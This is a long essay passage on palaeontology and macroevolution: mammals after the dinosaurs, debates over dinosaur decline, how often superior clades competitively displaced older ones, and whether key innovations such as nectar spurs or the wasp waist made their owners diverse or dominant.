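For more than four million years after the dinosaurs died out, eutherians remained almost as limited in form as before. Earlier work on the same data had found that they evolved unusually fast in those years, but they did so within a narrow range of forms. When the limits did loosen, they loosened most for animals under 100 grams. Dinosaurs are a poor explanation for that, because even the smallest adult dinosaurs weighed about four times as much, and ecosystem models that the team cites suggest that dinosaurs, including young ones, hardly competed with animals so small.

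Brocklehurst and colleagues suspect that other mammals held back the therians, the group that contains marsupials, placentals and their closest extinct relatives. Nearly all living mammals are therians. In the dinosaurs' time, therians shared the land with several older branches of the mammal family tree, which had been much freer to evolve new forms. The older branches' levelling-off points were 0.93 and 1.11, compared with 0.64 for therians. The team argues that these branches already held many of the niches for small mammals, which limited therians to the rest.

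The best-documented rivals are the multituberculates, which included leaf-eaters, fruit-eaters and tree-climbers. They survived the asteroid and reached their greatest variety just after it. They then declined at about the time therians began to produce new forms, and were extinct by the end of the Eocene. On the southern continents, where therians were rare in the Cretaceous, two other old groups dominated. Both lost much of their diversity around the time of the impact, and therians spread there soon afterwards.

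If this is right, the asteroid removed two groups of incumbents at different speeds. It killed the dinosaurs outright, which opened the niches for large animals. The older mammals took several million years more to decline, and until then they occupied many of the niches for small animals.

The evidence for the second part is much weaker than the evidence that therians were confined. It rests mainly on timing, but in the late Paleocene the climate also warmed, productive forests of flowering plants expanded, and several early therian groups with unspecialised diets declined alongside the multituberculates. Brocklehurst and colleagues acknowledge that this environmental change, together with a trend towards specialisation, might explain some of the pattern without incumbency. The tightening they found in multituberculates is not statistically significant. One of the four data sets for the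 earlier period did not show therians to be more confined than the oldest branches, and most of the fossils come from the northern hemisphere.

It is also unclear why the multituberculates died out. The dates are consistent with either a changing climate or early rodents and primates taking their food. If climate was the cause, this is another case of opportunistic replacement. If competition was, it is competitive displacement, and the most interesting part of the story would be what happened after the dinosaurs died out.

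### Were the dinosaurs already declining?

Palaeontologists have argued for more than 30 years about whether dinosaurs were already in decline before the asteroid hit. If dinosaurs were thriving, mammals needed the impact to replace them, but if dinosaurs had been dwindling for millions of years, mammals might have taken over their niches anyway.

Some of the evidence for dinosaur decline comes from the same fossils that show the rise of mammals. Close and Reijenga found fewer dinosaur species in the last stage of the Cretaceous, the Maastrichtian, than in the stage before, both locally and across North America. They also found that faunas in different places had become more alike. The number of species in a region grows roughly as a power of the region's size. For land vertebrates as a whole, the exponent fell from 0.44 to 0.14, so a region ten times as large would once have had about 2.7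 times as many species, but by the Maastrichtian only about 1.4 times as many.

Another argument is that palaeontologists mistook growth stages of one species for separate species. *Cranial Growth and Variation in Edmontosaurs* (2011) examined how the skulls of certain duck-billed dinosaurs changed as they grew. It concludes that only one duck-billed species lived in North America at the very end of the Cretaceous, fewer than palaeontologists had counted.

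Evidence from outside North America is scarcer. A Russian-language news report, bb.lv's *Динозавры начали вымирать задолго до падения астероида* (2026), describes a study by Chinese researchers of about a thousand samples of eggs and eggshell from the Shanyang Basin in central China. It dates the samples to between 68.2 and 66.4 million years ago, near the end of the Cretaceous, and says that the researchers found only three kinds of egg, two from oviraptors and one from a duck-billed dinosaur. Three is few, but a count of eggs misses any species whose eggs didn't fossilise there, and the researchers thought that tyrannosaurs and long-necked sauropods lived nearby. The samples also stop about 400,000 years before the impact.

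The main reply is that dinosaurs only seem to have declined before their extinction, because fewer rocks from that time preserve their fossils. *Ecological niche modelling does not support climatically-driven dinosaur diversity decline* (Chiarenza and colleagues, 2019) used 1,973 finds of horned dinosaurs, duck-billed dinosaurs and tyrannosaurs to model which climates had suited them. *Long-term climatic changes did not cause the extinction of non-avian dinosaurs*, a post by one of the team, reports that suitable climates persisted in North America until the extinction. But the area where sediment could bury and preserve bones shrank as the early Rocky Mountains rose and the sea that had covered the middle of the continent drew back. More recently, Chris Dean of University College London and his colleagues examined the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous in North America. According to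 the magazine Cosmos, they also think the apparent decline may come from a shortage of fossils.

In October 2025 Andrew Flynn and his colleagues reported new dates for dinosaurs from the San Juan Basin in New Mexico. The site lacks the thin layer of clay that usually marks the asteroid impact, so the team combined other methods, according to the Science News article *Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests*. Magnetic minerals showed that the rocks formed during one of several periods when the Earth's magnetic field was reversed. The youngest crystals in the sandstone were 66.38 million years old, so the sandstone can't be older than that. The dinosaurs therefore lived within about the last 380,000 years before the impact, at the same time as *Tyrannosaurus* and *Triceratops* in Montana.

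The New Mexico dinosaurs were also a different set of species from those in the north, and included *Alamosaurus*, a giant sauropod. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Rewrote the Story of the Dinosaurs' Final Days* (2026), which reprints a university announcement, quotes Flynn as saying that the dinosaurs were "not on their way out". In National Geographic's *New evidence reveals dinosaurs were thriving right up to the moment the asteroid hit*, Manabu Sakamoto, who took no part in the work and had argued in 2016 for a long decline, calls the dating a significant contribution.

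This seems to contradict Close and Reijenga, who found unusually little regional difference among Maastrichtian dinosaurs. They had downloaded their data in 2023, before the new dates appeared. But both results could be right. Flynn's team found clear differences between places at one moment near the end, while Close and Reijenga found that regional differences had shrunk from one stage to another. A rich community in New Mexico shows that dinosaurs were doing well there, but not whether they had been doing better ten million years earlier. Close and Reijenga concede that the rocks of the two stages may differ in ways they could not correct for.

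The New Mexico fossils make it hard to believe that dinosaurs were close to dying out on their own, at least in western North America. The number of species may still have fallen somewhat, and nobody has comparably precise dates from most of the world.

Even a real decline would not make mammals its cause. Local mammal diversity did rise in the Maastrichtian as dinosaur diversity fell, which might look like displacement in progress. Close and Reijenga discuss changes in vegetation, mountains, sea level, climate and volcanic activity as possible reasons for the shifts, and do not propose that mammals were taking anything from dinosaurs. Animals that mostly weighed under a kilogram were in no position to take food from a duck-billed dinosaur. (Eating its eggs is another matter, and species counts can't test it.)

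### Incumbents without a catastrophe

Nobody can say what would have happened if the asteroid had missed, but the best evidence is the time before it hit. Mammals had well over 100 million years to evolve into large land animals, yet none grew much heavier than a medium-sized dog. In that time they lost and regained much of their variety without moving into the dinosaurs' niches. Incumbency therefore gave the dinosaurs a large advantage.

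Nobody has shown that mammals would have made better large animals than dinosaurs did. Mammals may have taken over because they were the best of what was left. If so, their long exclusion shows how hard it is for an ordinary newcomer to enter an occupied niche, but it is little evidence of how a clearly superior one would fare. The turtles are a closer match for that case, because the newcomers among them had an identifiable advantage. They replaced the incumbents repeatedly, though it took millions of years each time.

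Incumbents have this protection only while newcomers must wait for a vacancy. If newcomers in the model could also evict incumbents, at an average rate of once per niche per million years, and nothing else changed, they would hold half of the niches after about 700,000 years instead of about 90 million.

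## How often has a superior group driven out an older one?

To look for cases in which a newer group drove out an older one, palaeontologists usually pick two *clades* (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants) and count the species, genera or families in each through time. In some pairs, the older clade shrinks while the newer one grows. Palaeontologists call this pattern a *double wedge* because, on a chart, one band tapers as the other widens.

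Competition could certainly cause one group to replace another. Fraser, Soul and colleagues (2021) describe how in *Investigating Biotic Interactions in Deep Time*. Where two species need the same food or space, the weaker competitor grows more slowly or ends up with a smaller population. If this happens often enough and over a large enough area, species disappear, and eventually perhaps the whole clade.

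Many other histories would produce the same chart. A cooling climate could harm one clade and suit the other. The two might seldom have met, since many charts show worldwide totals. Or the newcomers might only have filled niches that were already empty, as the turtles may have done. Timing can rule out competition, as it does for South America's sparassodonts, but showing that competition happened is much harder to do from timing.

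### Sepkoski's model

In 1996 the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski examined what diversity curves should look like if competition did shape them. His *coupled logistic model* takes equations that ecologists use for competing populations and applies them to numbers of genera or families. A simple version for two groups is

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₁ + *N*₂)/*K*₂)

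*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of genera in the older and newer groups, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change. Each *r* is the rate at which a group would add genera, after subtracting extinctions, in a nearly empty world. Each *K* is the total number of genera, counting both groups, at which that group stops growing. The sum *N*₁ + *N*₂ appears in both equations, so a new genus in either group slows the growth of both. If *K*₂ is larger than *K*₁, the newer group is the better competitor, because it can keep adding genera in a world too crowded for the older one.

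To illustrate what this predicts with made-up numbers, suppose *K*₁ is 100, *K*₂ is 150 and both *r*s are 0.05 per million years, with 80 older genera and 40 newer ones at the start. The total of 120 is above the older group's limit and below the newer group's, so the older group loses 0.8 genera per million years while the newer one gains 0.4, which is the start of a double wedge. If nothing disturbs them, the two groups are equal in size after about 35 million years, and the older one eventually disappears.

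Now suppose that a mass extinction at the start kills half of each group. The total falls to 60, below both limits, so both groups grow. The older group peaks at about 55 genera some 35 million years later, when the newer group has about 45, and then declines again. Two groups can therefore be competing even while both are growing. In this example, a mass extinction that hits both groups equally slows the takeover slightly, so an extinction that speeds up a takeover has probably hit the older group harder.

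Benton and Emerson (2007), citing Sepkoski himself, point out in *How did life become so diverse?* that a good fit to such equations shows that the data are consistent with competition but doesn't rule out explanations without it. They also see no evidence that the Earth has a fixed capacity for species, which Sepkoski assumed from studies of islands. The diversity of the animals that dominate the sea today has risen for the last 100 million years without levelling off.

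Sepkoski had earlier applied the same approach to all marine animals, sorted into three successive "faunas". Alroy (2004), in *Are Sepkoski's evolutionary faunas dynamically coherent?*, rebuilt that version and re-examined it using Sepkoski's own compilation of genera. According to Benton and Emerson, the faunas turned out not to be coherent groups and did not replace one another as expected.

### Clams and brachiopods

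The best-known double wedge involves brachiopods and bivalves, the group that includes clams. Brachiopods look something like clams, with two shells, and also filter food from the water, but the two groups are not closely related. Brachiopods were more diverse before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, and bivalves have been more diverse since.

The case for competition was reasonable. Steele-Petrovic (1979), in *The physiological differences between articulate brachiopods and filter-feeding bivalves*, argued that the two groups needed much the same food and space throughout their history, and that bivalves had considerably more energy available for reproduction. Naturalists had long taken the chart itself as evidence that clams were generally superior.

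Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, replotted the numbers and found no gradual replacement. The numbers of clam and brachiopod genera were positively correlated both before and after the Permian extinction, considered separately, though Gould and Calloway allowed that some of the correlation might come from changes in how much rock survives. In both intervals, clams increased while brachiopods stayed roughly steady. The extinction reversed the two groups' relative numbers by devastating the brachiopods and doing the clams relatively little harm.

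As Sepkoski's model shows, though, numbers that rise together don't rule out competition. A better test is to measure separately how fast each group forms new genera and how fast it loses them, then check whether changes in one group predict changes in the other. Liow, Reitan and Harnik did this in 2015, using equations that allow for random fluctuation. They found that brachiopods formed new genera faster when bivalves were dying out faster. Fraser and colleagues interpret this as a release of brachiopods from competition, and note that climate had no significant link with the rate at which either group formed genera.

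Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues dispute that reading in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* (2023). They used about 332,000 fossil finds from the last 487 million years, then corrected the names and dates for the Permian to the Jurassic in detail and added some 6,000 finds from China. They object that in the 2015 results brachiopod extinctions also appeared to cause brachiopod originations. A mass extinction kills members of both groups, and both then form new genera quickly, so bivalve losses would come before brachiopod gains even if the two never competed. Reitan and Liow reanalysed the data with a model that considered all the rates together and still found the link. But Guo and colleagues think some of the other links in that model, such as bivalve extinctions causing brachiopod extinctions, make little ecological sense.

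Guo and colleagues found that brachiopods formed fewer new genera when bivalves were diverse, which at first seemed to support competition. But bivalves also formed fewer new genera at those times, and both effects were prominent after mass extinctions and vanished in quieter times. The team also separated clams that live on the seafloor, as most brachiopods do, from those that burrow into it. If competition mattered, the surface clams should have had the stronger effect, but the diversity of the burrowers was strongly linked to how fast all three groups formed genera, which suggests a shared response to mass extinctions.

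The rest of the history also fits poorly with the idea that bivalves drove brachiopods out. Sepkoski's model needs brachiopods to have been declining well before the Permian extinction, but they were highly diverse in the Permian. During the extinction they died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves, and several whole orders vanished. The surviving orders recovered, and by the Middle to Late Jurassic they were about as diverse as they had been in the Permian. Bivalves diversified in the exceptionally hot seas just after the extinction, while brachiopods mostly diversified once the water had cooled. Bivalves may well have been superior in an important way, because they coped better with a catastrophe, but they could have done so without taking anything from brachiopods.

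Later statistics shifted the dispute from totals to rates, and the evidence so far supports Gould and Calloway's view better than the idea that clams outcompeted brachiopods. But Guo and colleagues tested possible causes only for the Permian to the Jurassic, and clams pulled far ahead mostly in the Cretaceous and afterwards. The team doesn't know why brachiopods formed new genera more slowly in that later period.

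### Surveys of many replacements

Researchers tend to choose individual cases because they look like competition. Benton and Storrs (1992), in *Replacement events among tetrapods*, avoided this by starting from every family of tetrapods (the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants) from the Devonian to the present. They sorted the families by body size, diet, habitat and region, then asked how often a new family had overlapped in time with a possible competitor in the same category or had followed closely after one. They regarded overlap or close succession as the least one should expect if the families had competed.

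Only about 5% of cases passed. Multituberculates and rodents were one, which fits the suspicion that early rodents contributed to the multituberculates' extinction. Ichthyosaurs and mosasaurs, two groups of marine reptiles, were another. Most families seem to have arisen in combinations of diet, size and habitat that no earlier family had occupied.

The 5% includes pairs that only overlapped, so the number of real displacements could be lower. It could also be higher, because sorting whole families can hide competition between individual species. The figure seems to be a share of all new families, most of which replaced no other group, so it doesn't mean that 95% of replacements were opportunistic.

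In *Beyond competition*, Lidgard (2002) compared the evidence palaeontologists had given for 30 large-scale "competitive displacements" claimed over 50 years. Most studies assumed without justification that the two groups lived in equivalent ways. Most also counted families over whole geological intervals, which can't show whether the rivals lived in the same places. They usually attributed the older group's decline to faster extinction and ignored whether it was also forming fewer new members. Few documented a shift in geography or abundance, although Lidgard thought this could provide strong independent support. He gave no count of how many claims were right, so his review mainly shows that the published claims are a poor guide to how often displacement happens.

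The traditional story of the dinosaurs' rise was that they outcompeted the crurotarsans, the branch of reptiles that includes crocodiles. The two groups shared the land for about 30 million years in the Late Triassic. Stephen Brusatte and colleagues tested the story in *Superiority, Competition, and Opportunism in the Evolutionary Radiation of Dinosaurs* (2008) by comparing the groups' skeletons. The crurotarsans had the wider range of body forms, and the skeletons of both groups evolved at about the same rate. Most crurotarsans then died out at the end of the Triassic, while the dinosaurs survived. This doesn't prove that the two never competed, because a group can be varied and still be losing ground, but it doesn't look like a steady decline of the crurotarsans over 30 million years. Brusatte's team concluded that luck had mattered more than superiority.

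### The best evidence for competition

Bryozoans come closest to showing directly, in the fossil record, one group driving out another. These tiny animals live in colonies, many of which spread as crusts over shells and stones. When two colonies meet, one often grows over the other, and both can fossilise in that position. The newer cheilostome bryozoans have become far more diverse than the older cyclostomes. According to counts by the palaeontologist Frank McKinney, cheilostomes have overgrown cyclostomes in about two thirds of these encounters, and that share has not tended to rise over roughly 100 million years.

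Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard (2000), in *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans*, asked whether these small contests could explain the worldwide numbers. The coupled logistic model matched the history of both groups, as long as it included a mass extinction like the one at the end of the Cretaceous. Other explanations might fit equally well. This case is stronger than that of the brachiopods because there is direct evidence that cheilostomes usually win when the two groups meet, though cyclostomes are still alive.

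The dog family is the best-known case on land. Three subfamilies succeeded one another in North America, and only the last, which includes wolves and foxes, survives. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (2015), Daniele Silvestro and colleagues tested whether climate, body size or the diversity of other carnivores best explained the changes. They concluded that competition from several groups of carnivores, probably including both cats and other dogs, drove the two older subfamilies to extinction, and that it mattered more than climate or body size. The proposed competitors were at least broadly similar predators living on one continent. But the evidence is a statistical link between carnivore diversity and extinction rates, and nobody can observe which animals took prey from which others.

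In some cases, the older group seems to have declined because it formed too few new species. *Drivers of diversification in sharks and rays* (2025), a review, cites a single study that found evidence that the order that includes great white sharks formed species more slowly as the order that includes requiem and hammerhead sharks diversified. According to the review, the newer sharks probably also moved into niches left by extinctions.

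One group can be superior to another without being better at getting food, as two snail families show. Roy (1996), in *The roles of mass extinction and biotic interaction in large-scale replacements*, studied the aporrhaids and the strombids, which evolved from them and include the conchs. Both feed mainly on algae and detritus, and both leap away from predators, but in experiments strombids averaged about 67 centimetres per minute and aporrhaids only 14. Roy suggested that predators that hunted both would catch more of the slower aporrhaids, so the presence of strombids could harm aporrhaids even without a shortage of food. Yet strombids stayed rare until the end of the Cretaceous, when the mass extinction removed about 76% of aporrhaid genera and left strombid diversity untouched. Most of the replacement happened after that extinction. Some also happened in ordinary times, because strombids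 formed new genera faster, not because aporrhaids died out faster. Four species of aporrhaids survive today, mostly in cooler and deeper water.

### Flowering plants and their predecessors

The largest replacement of this kind happened among plants, when flowering plants spread in the Cretaceous and many gymnosperms (conifers, cycads and their relatives) declined. Fabien Condamine and colleagues combined fossils with dated family trees of living conifers in *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling* (2020). They found that conifers began dying out faster in the middle of the Cretaceous, and that the spread of flowering plants explained this better than climate did. The agreement between the two kinds of data strengthens the finding, because gaps in the fossil record don't affect a family tree built from DNA in the same way.

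A much broader analysis does not clearly repeat the result. Ma, Condamine and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Global Land Plant Diversification Dynamics Across the Phanerozoic*, used 39,857 fossil finds and a family tree of 30,278 living species. They use flowering plants and gymnosperms to illustrate what displacement would look like, but don't report such a link among their findings. They grouped all gymnosperms together, which could hide an effect on conifers.

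Ma and colleagues did find an earlier pattern that resembles displacement. From the Permian to the Early Cretaceous, ferns and their allies, which are older than gymnosperms, formed fewer new genera when gymnosperms were diverse. But gymnosperms also formed fewer when they themselves were diverse, much as bivalves did. After flowering plants appeared, the link reversed, and more ferns died out when gymnosperms were less diverse. The team cautions that such correlations can't distinguish competition from a shared response to a changing environment.

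The outcome also depends on whether one counts species or land. *Gymnosperm Resprouting*, a review, gives about 1,000 living species of gymnosperms, the older group, and more than 350,000 of flowering plants, yet notes that conifers cover much of North America and Eurasia. *Insights on the persistence of pines (Pinus species) in the Late Cretaceous* reports that gymnosperm groups such as the Bennettitales died out, while modern conifers came through the rise of flowering plants much better than other gymnosperms.

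### Why rivals often fail to exclude each other

Stanley (2008), in *Predation defeats competition on the seafloor*, argues that superior species seldom crowd out weaker ones among seabed animals, although most of the statistical cases assume that they will, given time. Predators and physical disturbance kill so many animals that one species can rarely monopolise a resource, except locally and temporarily. The species that holds a spot is often just the one that got there first.

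Experiments with living animals partly support this. Guo and colleagues cite cage experiments in which mussels increased deaths among brachiopods, especially when no predators were present. On an open seabed, predators may keep this harm from accumulating. Clams and brachiopods also coexist in places today, and brachiopods are much more abundant in some regions.

A weaker competitor can also survive if the stronger one can't reach all the good habitat. *The influence of reproductive mode on resource competition and diversity patterns* (Mitchell and Manica, 2026) describes this among some of the oldest known animals, which lived about 574 million years ago. Many spread by sending out filaments with clones attached, so even the dominant species could colonise only nearby ground. That left room for weaker competitors in the same community.

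Fraser and colleagues think palaeontologists have been too quick to dismiss competition and other interactions between species. Long records of climate are easier to obtain than long records of which species ate or crowded others, so researchers have mostly tested climate and credited interactions only with what climate failed to explain. Fraser and colleagues want models that include both from the start. Their criticism is fair and shows that competition may have been missed, but it doesn't answer Stanley's reason for expecting competition to be weak, at least on the seafloor. His argument has less force for dogs and cats, because they are the predators.

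The newer models don't automatically favour competition either. Fraser and colleagues cited the clams and brachiopods as an example of what such models could reveal, but two years later Guo and colleagues applied another such model to the same animals and found no long-term competition. Both approaches use the number of genera as a proxy for competition between individuals, but a clade with few genera may still have billions of individuals.

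### How common is competitive displacement?

Nobody has a defensible estimate of what percentage of replacements happened because a superior group drove out an older one. In the broadest survey, competition could explain about one in twenty cases, and closer study has weakened several of the most famous claims, including those about clams and dinosaurs. There are good candidates among bryozoans, dogs and conifers, and weaker ones among sharks, snails and ferns. Whole clades seem to have displaced one another only occasionally, but that judgement is based on the cases people have examined, which are not a random sample.

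Missing fossils can hide real displacements. Suppose that two clades each leave a fossil about once every two million years. On average, the last fossil of the older clade will date from two million years before it died out, and the first fossil of the newer one from two million years after it arrived. If the clades actually lived together for three million years, there would on average be a gap of one million years between those two fossils, and the newer clade would seem to have arrived after the older one died out.

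Coarse dates can have the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues kept fossils dated only to the Norian, a stage of the Triassic that lasted about 18 million years. If one clade died out early in such a stage and another appeared late in it, a count by stages would wrongly show that they coexisted.

The fastest displacements would be the hardest to recognise. Fraser and colleagues estimate that most of the fossil record has a resolution of thousands to millions of years, which is too coarse to capture interactions between individuals. If a newcomer eliminated an incumbent within a few centuries, the older species would seem to vanish at the same moment the newer one appeared. A sudden change of climate followed by quick recolonisation could leave the same fossil pattern.

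## Do major innovations make their owners dominant?

When one group of organisms replaces another, biologists often credit a trait that only the newer group had. Rosenzweig and McCord, for example, credited the turtles' bending neck. They use the term *key adaptation* for a trait that helps its owners compete for niches that already exist. A *key innovation* is a new trait that lets its owners use resources or habitats they could not use before. Powered flight, for example, let insects, birds and bats reach food that their walking relatives could not.

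The argument from human dominance treats intelligence as something like a key innovation. It would gain support if other key innovations had regularly made their owners dominant. But most of the evidence is about the number of species in groups rather than their dominance.

### Three separate claims

People who call a trait a key innovation may mean that it opened new resources, made its owners diversify faster, or made them dominant. The biologist Aryeh Miller uses the term for features that make a major ecological shift possible, whatever happens afterwards. Fernandez Mazuecos (2019) follows Heard and Hauser's 1995 definition, which requires the trait to have raised the clade's diversification rate, the rate at which it forms new species minus the rate at which it loses them. Neither definition includes dominance, meaning a large share of a region's land, food or living matter.

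A trait can bring a group new resources, more species or ecological dominance without bringing all three. Wainwright and Price (2016) surveyed five new ways of feeding among wrasses, a family of reef fish. All five changed which resources the fish used, but most were not followed by much further diversification. Jablonski (2017) points out in *Approaches to Macroevolution* that flamingos and anteaters look strikingly different from their ancestors, yet both groups have few species. Conifers also have few species, but they still cover huge areas of land. Jablonski calls a clade's diversification and its rise to ecological dominance "two very different issues".

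Biologists mostly test whether major innovations increase diversification, because counting species is easier than measuring dominance. According to *Floral specialization and angiosperm diversity*, the number of species is the common measure of evolutionary success.

### The sister-clade test

A clade with a new trait may have many species simply because it is old. The *sister-clade test* controls for age by comparing the clade with its closest relative that lacks the trait. The two have had the same time to form species since they split, and they share what they inherited from their common ancestor. If the trait speeds up diversification, the clade that has it should usually have more species.

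A single comparison is weak evidence because, if the trait had no effect, either clade would be equally likely to be larger (ignoring ties), and the predicted result would occur by chance half the time. If the trait evolved independently five times and the clades with it had more species than their sister clades every time, the probability of that happening by chance would be (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, which is about 3%. A single failure would make the evidence much weaker, since the probability of getting at least four successes out of five by chance is 6/32, or about 19%.

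This version of the test ignores how much larger one clade is. Columbines, garden flowers of the genus *Aquilegia*, have about 70 species, while their sister genus has one. In the simplest model of diversification, every living species is equally likely to be the next to split, so every division of a given number of species between two sister clades is equally likely. With four species, divisions of 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 each have a probability of 1/3. With 71 species there are 70 possible divisions, so 70–1 in the columbines' favour has a probability of 1/70.

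The figure of 1/70 overstates the evidence against luck. Botanists noticed the columbines partly because they have so many species, and among thousands of pairs of sister clades some will be very uneven by chance. Even if columbines really did diversify faster, the comparison doesn't show why, because it supports every trait that arose on their branch after the split equally well. Repeated origins of a trait also help identify the cause, because the same unrelated trait is unlikely to have arisen alongside it each time.

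### Nectar spurs and seeds carried by ants

Columbines are the best-known example. Their flowers have nectar spurs, slender hollow tubes that hold nectar at or near the far end, and their sister genus has none. Spurs occur in at least 15 families of flowering plants, according to Koopman and Ayers, so botanists can repeat the comparison in other groups. Hodges (2015), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Floral Morphology in Aquilegia*, reviews his 1995 work with Michael Arnold and later studies. In the vast majority of independent origins, the clade with spurs had many more species than its sister. Ree, in *Detecting the Historical Signature of Key Innovations Using Stochastic Models*, tested whether columbine lineages with spurs split at shorter intervals. He found much stronger support for an effect of spurs on diversification than earlier tests had.

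Experiments also suggest how spurs could help new species form. In California, *Aquilegia formosa* has hanging red flowers with medium-length spurs, and *Aquilegia pubescens*, with which it can interbreed, has upright pale flowers with long spurs. When Hodges and a colleague set out both kinds in an array, hummingbirds almost always visited the red flowers and hawkmoths almost always visited the pale ones. They then shortened the spurs of some pale flowers. Hawkmoths visited these as often as the others but didn't have to push in as deeply, so their bodies barely touched the reproductive organs and much more pollen stayed in the flower. In another trial, turning pale flowers to hang down deterred hawkmoths.

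Spur length therefore affects whether pollen moves between plants, while the colour and angle of the flower affect which animals visit. Two populations with different pollinators seldom exchange pollen and can become separate species without either being better at finding light, water or soil. This is good evidence that spurs increase the number of species, but it hardly shows dominance, since columbines could split without taking ground from other plants, and *A. pubescens* lives only in the southern Sierra Nevada.

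A larger test involves plants whose seeds carry a fatty attachment that ants eat. The ants take the seed to their nest, remove the attachment and leave the seed in a chamber or rubbish heap, where it is often safer from seed-eating animals. They carry it only about a metre on average, so plant populations easily become isolated. In *Ants Sow the Seeds of Global Diversification in Flowering Plants*, Lengyel, Gove and colleagues (2009) compared 101 lineages that evolved this trait independently with their sister clades. The ant-dispersed clade had more species in 68 of the comparisons, a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. On average, it had more than twice as many species as its sister.

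The trait evolved too many times for luck to be a serious explanation. But in about a third of the comparisons, the groups with the trait did not have more species than their sister groups. In South Africa's Cape region and most of the tropics, they had about as many on average. The effect can be real but modest, raising the chance of having more species from one in two to about two in three.

### Traits that arose only once

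Many of the most celebrated innovations did not evolve repeatedly like this. In 2015 Maddison and FitzJohn showed that common statistical methods can handle such cases badly. Suppose that a trait evolved once, in the ancestor of 1,000 living species, and that an unrelated change on a nearby branch made the same species diversify quickly. All 1,000 now have both the trait and a history of fast diversification. A statistical test can then produce overwhelming evidence that the two are linked, even though each change happened only once.

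In *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, Boyko and Beaulieu think it may help to include unobserved traits that also affect the outcome in the statistical model. The model can then attribute the pattern to an unmeasured trait, which makes a false link less likely, but no model can make up for the lack of a second origin when a trait has evolved only once.

The narrow waist of wasps lets a female bend her abdomen and drive her egg-laying tube or stinger into a target. Ants and bees inherited it, but sawflies, which belong to the same insect order, lack it. Blaimer, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, built a dated family tree of the order from the DNA of 765 insects in 94 families. Their best model, which allowed for unobserved traits, linked the waist to faster diversification. But the team suspects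 the link arises because every burst of diversification they found was in a waisted lineage, while the lineages without waists have few species today. The waist evolved once, and those bursts mostly came long afterwards. Higher extinction among sawflies and their relatives may also explain part of the difference.

Testing innovations by how fast their owners diversify has a deeper problem. A trait that lets a lineage live in a fundamentally new way may add species to the larger group without making that lineage diversify faster than its sister. Suppose a clade has room for 100 species, and one lineage evolves a way to live in caves, where there is room for 20 more. The total can now rise to 120, even if the cave-dwellers never form species faster than their relatives outside. The innovation would look like a failure in a comparison of rates, although it opened new resources.

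### Long delays

If an innovation caused its owners' success, the success should not start long before the innovation, and a long delay afterwards suggests that something else was also needed. *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification* applies this reasoning to the specialised throat jaws of wrasses and parrotfish. If most of the species belong to young, fast-growing branches that appeared long after the jaws, the jaws are a weak explanation for the number of species.

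Blaimer and colleagues date the wasp waist to about 226 million years ago. Two methods for finding changes in diversification rate both detected an increase about 123 million years ago, roughly 100 million years after the waist evolved, among most of the stinging wasps and their descendants. Both also detected an increase about 66 million years ago, among most bees. One method found another increase near the waist's origin, but the support was poor.

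About 234 million years ago, just before the waist evolved, some of the same insects became *parasitoids*, whose larvae grow by eating a single host. About 70% of described species in the order still live this way, but Blaimer and colleagues found no sign that the habit sped up diversification when it appeared. They suggest that parasitoids became numerous partly because they had so long to form species and could follow their hosts as the hosts diversified. Other studies date the origin of this group to anywhere from about 200 to 270 million years ago, so the delay may have been shorter or longer, but there was still a delay on any of these dates.

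Mammals may be a similar case on a larger scale. Jablonski lists warm-blooded metabolism among the traits that should have brought success immediately but did so only after a long delay, which ended for large mammals when the dinosaurs went extinct.

Jablonski describes three kinds of explanation for such delays. One is that the delay is an illusion. If a clade begins with one species and grows by a steady 5% per million years, it will have about 11 species after 50 million years, 130 after 100 million and 1,500 after 150 million. Someone looking at the fossils would see a long quiet period and then a sudden increase in species, though the growth rate never changed. Gaps in the fossil record can also hide a clade's early members. Steady growth can't fully explain the wasps' delay, because Blaimer's team estimated their growth rates and found that some rose.

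Other delays end when a further trait evolves. The stinger, a modified egg-laying tube, appeared about 142 million years ago, but some members of the earliest branches of stinging wasps still lay eggs through it. Wasps in the branches that later diversified faster have an extra subdivision in the sting's shaft, which may make the sting more precise. Blaimer and colleagues suggest that the stinger affected diversification only after a series of such changes.

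The remaining delays end because of a change in the animals' surroundings, such as a mass extinction that removes their rivals or a climate shift that expands their habitat. From about 105 million years ago, several groups of parasitoid wasps switched to feeding on plants. Some laid their eggs in plant tissue that swelled into galls, and others, the bees, collected pollen. These groups diversified unusually fast while flowering plants were spreading. Their diversification depended on the flowers as well as on mouths and habits suited to plants.

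### Innovation plus opportunity

One defence of the idea that key innovations matter is that they work only when there is an opportunity to use them. Jablonski thinks a clade often, perhaps almost always, needs both a change in the organism and a change in its surroundings to diversify greatly, and that these changes can happen millions of years apart. Similarly, Wagner (2017) separates a trait's origin from its eventual success in an environment where it is useful.

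Ecological opportunity can be used to explain any outcome unless it is defined. Wellborn and Langerhans (2014), in *Ecological opportunity and the adaptive diversification of lineages*, split it into two requirements. A newcomer has to be able to persist in the community, and its existing traits have to suit the new conditions badly enough for natural selection to push its populations in different directions. Columbines seem to meet both. Their spurs had already evolved in Asia, where bees probably pollinated them, before they reached North America and encountered hummingbirds. Flowers suited to hummingbirds evolved twice there, and flowers suited to hawkmoths then evolved from these at least five times.

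Several studies have compared how closely diversification follows new traits and surroundings. In *Correlates of Diversification in the Plant Clade Dipsacales*, Moore and Donoghue (2007) found that diversification in two plant families, including the valerians, followed movement into new areas more closely than new traits. *Macroevolutionary Analyses Suggest That Environmental Factors, Not Venom Apparatus, Play Key Role* reached a similar conclusion about a family of predatory sea snails. No branch of the family had diversified unusually fast, and the family grew because fewer of its species died out over roughly the last 25 million years.

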